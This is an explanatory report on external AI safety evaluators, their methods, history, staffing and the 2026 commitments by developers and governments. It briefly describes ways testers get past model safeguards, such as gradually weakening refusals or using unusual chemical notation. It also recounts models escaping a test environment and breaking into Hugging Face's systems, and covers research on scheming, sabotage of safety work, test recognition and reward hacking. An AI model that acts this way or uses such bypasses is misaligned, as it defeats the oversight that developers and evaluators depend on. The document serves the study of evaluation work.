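# Building expertise in external AI safety evaluation as developers begin to pay for it

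## What do external AI safety evaluators do, and how did the work begin?

An external AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models, attacks their safeguards, or checks the company's claims about their safety. (Many sources call this a "third-party evaluator".) The work centres on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has its own safety testers, who know the models better than outsiders do but work for a business that wants to launch its product. An outsider has less to lose, in principle, by reporting bad news, and may bring knowledge that AI companies are short of, such as experience in biosecurity or in breaking into corporate networks.

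The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private groups. On the government side, it names the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2026, leading developers promised to let external evaluators work inside their offices, which made the supply of qualified people a practical problem.

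People in the field use the terms "evaluation", "red teaming" and "audit" loosely. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In one common format, "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of data in a target computer system and see whether the model can use software tools to break in and find it. Red teaming is testing in which people act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or cause harm. An audit checks a company's practices and claims against stated criteria. Because it examines the organisation, an auditor may spend weeks on internal records and staff interviews without ever prompting a model.

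Outsiders easily mistake a test for an audit or a seal of approval. In its November 2024 post *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI explained that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

### Four different jobs

Measuring dangerous capabilities means finding out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or do it unaided. In spring 2026, for example, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, and it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says such testing requires knowledge of the harm in question, experience in modelling threats, and skill at getting a model to perform at its best. It adds that people who combine rigorous testing skill with deep domain knowledge are scarce.

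Attacking safeguards suits a different temperament. The tester assumes the model has dangerous knowledge and tries to get past the refusals and filters around it, perhaps by gradually weakening the model's refusals over a long conversation, or by writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation that the filter misses. The nearest existing profession is penetration testing, in which people break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The two kinds of tester also need different treatment from the developer. As Brundage and colleagues point out, someone testing the model wants unrestricted access. But a test of whether the company would notice a criminal, such as one who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, is useless if the company has marked the tester's account as special.

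Developers increasingly publish documents in which they argue that a model poses little risk of some kind and set out their evidence. Someone reviewing such an argument may run no tests. The reviewer checks each step from evidence to conclusion for faults such as circular reasoning, or treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. Reviewers need experience building or attacking structured safety arguments, and a willingness to challenge assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. The method's weakness, the Frontier Model Forum notes, is that the documents describe the design the developer intended, which may differ from the system it is running.

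The last job is auditing whether a company keeps its promises, which can involve checking small details. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, required fresh tests every three months, and according to a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 forum post, one round was three days late. The post's author also accused the company of relabelling a danger threshold as a warning line, then withdrew the charge after another commenter reread the policy's wording. Checking these matters required someone to read definitions closely and compare them with what staff did, but it didn't require machine learning skill. A full audit would cover much more, including security, governance and how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits and consider the top two infeasible for now.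 At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

### One engagement, from scope to report

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of how a capability test runs. The evaluator and developer first agree on which version of the model to test, when to test it, and for which harms. AISI works from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a particular ability could lead to real damage, and aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. The details of the test depend on the risk model. For example, if the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them.

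AISI then asks for access to the version of the model meant for release and to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, to train the model further on chosen tasks (fine-tuning), and to talk regularly with the developer's own testers. But developers typically give evaluators limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In return, evaluators must show that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system in which researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to view. AISI gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name.

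Evaluators mostly build their tests before the model arrives, because the launch date leaves no time afterwards. AISI writes, reviews and approves its methods and a draft of the report in advance. The tests range from question sets that software can grade to "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI sorts the tests into tiers. A light automated pass takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A surprising result triggers slower work by human experts, which can take several more weeks. A newcomer can go badly wrong by building a test that looks demanding but measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a bioweapons test that measures general knowledge of microbiology.

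Inexperience is most harmful at the next step, elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A model's first answer to a plain question is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it. Evaluators therefore rework the prompts, fine-tune the model, find ways around its refusals and build software that lets it use tools and try again. If they do this badly, the score comes out low, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model is harmless or the test was poor.

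Experienced teams have made this mistake. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's 2024 acknowledgment that some of its own evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in steps before it answers. Best-of-N lets it try N times and keeps the best attempt. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. An Anthropic employee replied in the thread that the model had been so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation would not have pushed it over them, and the post's author agreed that the risk was low. If a model is close to a threshold, the same mistake could lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that it is below it.

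Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their methods on the tasks they later use for the test. The standard remedy in machine learning is to keep two separate sets of tasks, one for tuning and one for testing.

Evaluators then judge the results. Another AI model often does the first grading, using a marking scheme written by experts, and AISI checks those grades against human ones. AISI also compares the scores with those of people or earlier models, since a percentage alone means little. Some low scores have technical causes. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who update a model halfway through a test, or who switch to a weaker version without saying so when their servers are busy. An experienced evaluator will suspect a technical problem in cases where a beginner may just record the score.

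The evaluator reports to the developer, ideally before launch, and sometimes to the public. What the public sees varies a great deal. Developers usually summarise outside tests in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, but Brundage and colleagues found that these summaries often omit the method and sometimes the evaluator's name. Clumsy scoping and reporting also do harm, but a colleague who reads the plan or the draft can catch them, whereas poor elicitation often leaves no sign in either.

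### A short history, 2022 to mid-2026

Outside testing of frontier models began by invitation. In 2022, ahead of the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to probe early versions. One group came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a passage from the GPT-4 system card in which OpenAI acknowledged the limits of ARC's testing. ARC's testers could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones they had. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the released model before anyone could reliably judge the dangers.

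In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to put their AI systems through internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each chose its own testers.

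Governments then built teams of their own. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. At an international summit at Bletchley Park that month, according to AISI, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The United States founded a counterpart, and in November 2024 the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

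OpenAI had meanwhile turned its invitations into a programme. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told an October 2024 workshop about a standing network of red teamers, specialist assessments by bodies such as the government institutes, and support for independent research. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that penetration testers have settled rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. He said he had no such rules for flaws in AI models, and just wrote a paper and posted it online.

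Private evaluators had few formal rights in these years. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* in 2024 to correct a belief that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. Its work on those models had been informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect a launch.

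Later that year, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that a more ambitious policy would include strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could yet perform such an audit and called the idea a "fabricated option". Someone from METR disagreed, conceding that METR was short of staff but saying that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

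Access has improved a good deal since then. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and they knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. Lawmakers have introduced requirements faster than auditing has developed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to bring in qualified external evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

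For narrow jobs, events in 2026 support METR's side of the 2024 argument. That March, Anthropic gave one METR employee nearly the same access as its own staff. Charnock and colleagues report that in three weeks the employee found several unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. A larger job went less smoothly. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI still withheld some access, as the investigators could not query the model involved. But they also had far more material than they could read, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

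## What have developers and lawmakers promised, and how many evaluators would that take?

The break-in at Hugging Face helped prompt a series of promises about outside evaluation. The earliest came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should make AI more capable at a slower pace so that safety work can keep up. He argued this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

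Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step at once and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The rest of the plan is a coordinated slowdown, first among companies in democratic countries and then globally. The slowdown depends on the evaluators because without them nobody outside a company could confirm that it was slowing down.

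Amodei has pledged "ongoing" access. Pre-release testers can move on to another company once the model ships, but a team that watches training has no natural end date, so each developer that makes this promise needs scarce evaluators indefinitely. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The parallel is imperfect because those supervisors work for the state, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

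Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Elon Musk of SpaceX signed for his AI company, xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign.

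The two-page text describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

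This is less than Amodei asked for. The outsider judges the company's controls, and the text, as Mascellino reports it, doesn't call for a permanent presence or the access an employee has. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover two quite different professions. A company could say it had complied whether it brought in a group that regularly tries to make models misbehave or a firm that normally certifies data security.

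The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

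Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks. On 5 November, METR published the first result of this work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

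OpenAI signed agreements with assessors about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire specialises in reading the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

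He welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that it falls short of the September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting the Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers agree with the criticism. The complaint is mainly about access, but the difference also affects how many evaluators are needed. A six-person team uses two person-years of work on a four-month project, but six person-years every year if it is ongoing.

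Amodei has since asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines five principles for legislation and lists "testing and auditing" separately from "embedded evaluators". If lawmakers adopted these principles, a developer would need both, and the two jobs call for different people.

### The December deadlines

The Accord gave no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and that evening the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim"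 to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards to check, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit in January. If a company asks its auditor to help draft the standards, the auditor will later have to judge controls that it helped design.

The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that starts in the spring. None of the five commitments gives a team size or requires the auditor to publish anything. The wording also leaves the job itself unclear. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will hire an auditor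 "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous work, but the Accord describes an assessment of controls, which an auditor could do in one visit a year.

Any signatory without an auditor on 3 December had four weeks to find one. Few AI evaluation groups could assemble a new team in that time, but ordinary assessment firms might. Executives at such firms have noticed the opportunity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) both come from people whose firms assess technology companies, and both argue for tightening the Accord to cover the auditors themselves. Both firms have a commercial interest in whether that happens. The articles also show that far more people could call themselves external AI auditors than can test a frontier model.

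### What the law adds

A company can let a voluntary pledge lapse when it becomes expensive or embarrassing, so evaluators can't safely hire staff based on one. Legal requirements are a better reason to hire. The firmest American example is Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028, leaving about a year to prepare.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months. If an assessment takes four months, as Apollo's at OpenAI will, one team could complete three a year. That is enough for three companies assessed annually but only one and a half assessed every six months, so the shorter cycle would require twice as many teams.

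Two California bills from 2025 would have affected the market less directly. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was optional, but would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Demand under such a scheme depends on how much developers fear being sued. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register would not create audits by itself, but it would help buyers see which auditors are available.

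The European Union's code of practice already calls for outside testing of models that pose systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta, which signed the Accord, declined to sign the code when the European Commission published it in July 2025.

The code lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model.

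The second exception is sensible, since a rule that nobody can follow would block releases or push companies towards unqualified testers. But it also means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the European rule, so a developer that would rather avoid outside scrutiny has little reason to help end the shortage.

### From a promise to competent work

Before a public promise leads to a useful finding, somebody has to approve a budget, agree on a contract, hire and train people, and give them time to learn the developer's systems. Some of these steps take much longer than others.

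Raising the money is probably the quickest step. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overheads, 72 of them would cost about $29 million a year, or just under $5 million for each of the six signatories. That is a small sum for companies that train frontier models but a large one for a nonprofit that relies on donors, so how quickly the money arrives depends on who pays.

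Contracts take weeks or months to negotiate. OpenAI's announcement has headings for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and publication. Lawyers on both sides can argue about each of these. Even after nine weeks, OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring systems. An evaluator that wants to work at six developers has to negotiate six times unless the companies adopt common terms.

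Anthropic's timetable looks much faster, with six people inside the company by mid-October and a report three weeks later. METR had already spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, one of its employees had worked inside the company in March, and it could send experienced staff. An organisation new to Anthropic, or a METR team made up of new recruits, would have taken longer.

Hiring and training are the slow steps, and announcements can do little to speed them up. The autumn's agreements mostly gave new assignments to existing organisations. When METR sends six people to Anthropic, they stop doing other work. The number of competent evaluators grows only when someone new learns the work, and that usually takes the time of someone who already knows it. So the few experienced evaluators must spend some of their time teaching just when demand for their findings is highest.

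Evaluators can also get more access than they have the skill to use. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even the Hugging Face investigators couldn't read everything they received, and a less skilled team with an employee's login would do worse.

On a rough timetable, organisations have little time to spare before the Illinois audits. Agreeing a contract might take two months and recruiting four, and a newcomer with a suitable background might need another six before doing useful work under supervision. If these steps happen one after another, an organisation that starts in January 2027 would have a working team in January 2028. It could save time by recruiting before it has a contract, but it would then have to pay the salaries even if the contract fell through. Large firms can take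 that risk more easily than small nonprofits.

### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has published a staffing plan for these promises, so the figures below are an illustration. Suppose each of the six signatories hosts two teams of six evaluators all year round. Six is the size of both METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. Two teams would allow one to concentrate on alignment and the other on misuse and safeguards, or one to be embedded and the other to carry out audits. The number of people needed is

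6 companies × 2 teams × 6 people = 72.

Keeping these promises would take about twice as many people as work at METR, the best-known private evaluator, which reportedly had a staff of 35 in mid-2026. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because other groups can also supply people, and some METR staff do research or keep the organisation running and could not join an embedded team.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

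| Assumption | Full-time evaluators needed | Multiple of METR's staff of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies, two permanent teams of six | 72 | 2.1 |
| Six companies, one permanent team of six | 36 | 1.0 |
| Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part, two permanent teams each | 36 | 1.0 |
| Amazon and Microsoft join the six, two permanent teams each | 96 | 2.7 |
| Six companies, one team of six for four months a year | 12 | 0.3 |
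| Six companies, one team of six for four months, twice a year | 24 | 0.7 |
| Six companies, two permanent teams, evaluators on site half the time | 144 | 4.1 |

The number of evaluators needed depends most on how long they stay with each developer. If every signatory copies OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo and repeats it once a year, they will need the equivalent of 12 full-time evaluators in total, whom existing organisations could probably find. If every signatory does what Amodei described, they will need several times as many. Either arrangement would count as having an external evaluator under the Accord. Resolving the dispute over whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise would therefore also help settle how large the profession has to become.

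The last row of the table may be more realistic than the first, because evaluators need time away from the developer to build tests, write reports, train colleagues and keep up with research. If those tasks take half their hours, keeping 72 desks filled takes 144 people. An organisation could employ fewer people by leaving some desks empty for part of the year, but nobody would be watching from those desks during that time.

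Sharing evaluators between companies would reduce the total needed, though probably by less than it seems. A developer would worry about admitting an evaluator who has seen a competitor's unreleased models and source code, and cooling-off periods could keep that person away from a rival for months. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which rules out many former employees who would otherwise need little training. Such rules leave fewer people to fill the same number of posts.

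Audits required by law may add to the number of evaluators needed. If the team of six that took four months is a fair guide, annual audits of six developers would take 12 full-time people and six-monthly assessments would take 24. If regulators accepted assessments made for other governments, the total would stay near 24. If each required its own, the total would be 36. Much of this work involves checking records and procedures, so ordinary audit firms could do a good part of it, but they would be less useful for finding out whether a model is hiding something.

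AI might let fewer evaluators do the same work, although someone has to check its results when it is as unreliable as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. Developers are also using AI to speed up their own research, which gives evaluators more to examine. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Some of these evaluators must also be experienced. Twelve teams need twelve leaders who know what to ask for on the first day, can tell a broken test from a safe model, and won't back down when the developer's staff disagree. New graduates can't fill those posts, however many apply. Employers will also have to keep hiring. If a fifth of 72 evaluators leave each year, their employers will need about 14 replacements annually to maintain that number.

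METR alone would need about a year to grow from 35 people to 72 if it doubled in size annually, nearly two years at 50% annual growth, and a little over three at 25%. Several organisations growing at once could add the same number of people sooner, provided they weren't hiring from one another.

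## Which organisations do the work now, and how did they grow?

METR and Apollo Research each had about 35 people in mid-2026. Their combined headcount is close to the 72 posts in the illustrative estimate, though not all of their staff test models. The other organisations doing this work are smaller nonprofits and specialist companies, two main government institutes, and consulting and certification firms that have moved into AI from other work.

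An evaluator's legal form affects how much outsiders can learn about it. American nonprofits have to file public tax returns, so anyone can look up METR's income and what it pays its senior staff. Private companies in the United States don't have to publish this information, and Apollo became one in 2026.

### METR and Apollo Research

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the team at ARC that later became METR. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with her, reports that METR has 35 staff. In November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and policy teams.

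METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Its *Why donate?* lists METR's main results, including the finding that the length of task an agent can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. It also lists a pilot assessment of the risk that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. All four companies took part in the assessment.

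Donors pay for nearly all of this. METR's income in 2024 was $13.6 million, with 99.7% from contributions and none from selling services, according to its tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million that year, about half of it on pay, and had $5.4 million left over. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. The companies do give it a significant amount of free model use, but METR doesn't publish its value.

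Apollo began in London in May 2023. Its founders came from research rather than a frontier developer. Marius Hobbhahn had been doing a doctorate in machine learning, and Lee Sharkey had worked at Conjecture, an AI start-up. Apollo specialises in "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Apollo's growth is unusually well documented. Apollo Research (2024) reported going from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Its *18-month update* (2024) counted five more hires in the six months to December 2024, and its mid-2026 job advert, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, describes a team of about 35. Apollo therefore added people at a rate of about a dozen a year at first and about ten a year since. If it keeps adding ten people a year, its percentage growth will fall, because ten recruits are a 50% increase for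 a team of 20 but less than 30% for a team of 35. Forecasts that assume evaluators will keep doubling in size should allow for this slowdown.

| | METR | Apollo Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | US nonprofit | Public benefit corporation since 2026, previously a nonprofit project | Part of the UK government |
| Began | 2022 inside ARC, independent since December 2023 | May 2023 | November 2023 |
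| Leaders' earlier employers | OpenAI | Universities, Conjecture | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Staff | 35 (mid-2026) | 7 (autumn 2023), 15 (May 2024), about 35 (mid-2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2025) |
| Income | $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all donations | Donations, contracts and investment, with no totals in its public updates | About £66 million a year from the government (2025) |
| Main risks tested | Loss of control, autonomous AI agents | Scheming, sabotage | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, weak safeguards, alignment |
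| Developers worked with | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |

Lack of money slowed Apollo in its first two years. It had grants from seven sources by May 2024, but its leaders spent much of their time raising funds. It also lost some people to industry because it couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries they expected. At the end of 2024 it had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars a year.

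In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It argued that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led its first round of investment. Apollo named the investors but not the amount raised. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold the seat. The other two directors can outvote him, so the protection depends a good deal on who they are.

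The investment also pays for work other than evaluation. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for companies that use them, and new offices in San Francisco and Washington. According to the update, evaluations are now the research team's second priority, behind studying how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo may well be right about the limits of these tests, but its priorities mean that its growth won't necessarily supply more evaluators.

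Embedded work reduces the number of companies that a team the size of Apollo Research can serve. Short tests before release let Apollo cover many models, and Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven models whose system cards include its results. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, the pilot at OpenAI will take up about a sixth of Apollo's staff for four months.

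### Smaller specialists

SecureBio, a nonprofit that grew out of Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work at MIT, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It has relied partly on grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant to SecureBio from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in the second half of 2023. Machine learning researchers cannot easily replace biologists in this work because they may not notice that a model's laboratory advice would fail in practice.

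Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, works on "AI control", or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. That made it a suitable partner for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, previously Redwood's chief scientist, so some of METR's growth has drawn staff away from another evaluator.

Irregular and EquiStamp are private companies. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI named it as one of its outside testers, alongside METR, Apollo and the two government institutes, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors, almost six times METR's income for 2024. Security testing has paying customers well beyond the frontier developers, which probably makes it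 easier to finance than research on loss of control.

EquiStamp builds and runs tests under contract. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, described the cost of one such job in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have had to buy information about those flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it, which is more than a small contractor can spend in the hope of finding a buyer later.

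OpenAI's other two embedded assessors are also young. Transluce, a nonprofit that academics from Berkeley and MIT founded in 2024, builds software for analysing how AI agents behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Goodfire is a venture-funded company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, which would have made one of OpenAI's four outside assessors part of OpenAI, and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

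### Governments as testers and customers

AISI is much larger than any of these specialist groups. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023, and about two years later it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. It recruited senior people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

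UK AISI is large enough to cover cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards and alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute had four models act as research assistants in a simulated frontier AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo specialises in similar work, but few other groups could repeat the study to check it.

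CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has had far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be its new director.

Governments have paid private evaluators too. In its first year, AISI hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and it is also one of METR's donors. The European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss of control. This income helps groups that want to avoid relying on developers, though METR describes the European contract as a small part of its funding.

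Brundage and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't do most of the auditing themselves, because they struggle to build and keep expertise and to adapt to new kinds of model. AISI is a partial counterexample, since it assembled a technical staff faster than any of the private groups whose growth is on record. But it had strong political backing, and CAISI's history suggests that other governments can't count on similar support.

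### Firms that already audit something else

Accenture and Schellman, both established firms, entered the field in very different ways. Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty, a London AI company that had more than 400 staff and had worked with AISI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Only some of Faculty's staff have tested frontier models, since much of its business was building AI systems for clients, but the purchase gave Accenture technical staff it would have needed years to recruit individually.

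Schellman is an accredited assessor that certifies companies against published standards, including ISO 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An assessor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for risks, reviews them on schedule and keeps records.

### How fast each route adds people

A new organisation led by former developer staff starts with the scarcest knowledge, because its founders know how models are trained and where a company's account of its own safety may be weak. But it starts small and tends to lack specialists in biology or formal audit procedure. Its early mistakes also use up the time of people the field can hardly spare. Apollo, whose founders had to learn some of what former developer staff already know, admitted after a year that it had tried to build an entirely new method for interpreting models in about nine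 months, and that it should have appointed official advisers sooner.

Philanthropy can fund a new group before it has customers, and it lets evaluators work on questions that no company would pay them to study. It speeds up growth more for some groups than for others. METR received much more than it spent in 2024, and Barnes now sees finding people as the constraint. Apollo had promising candidates that year but too little certainty about its income, and it is hard to offer someone a permanent job on a one-year grant.

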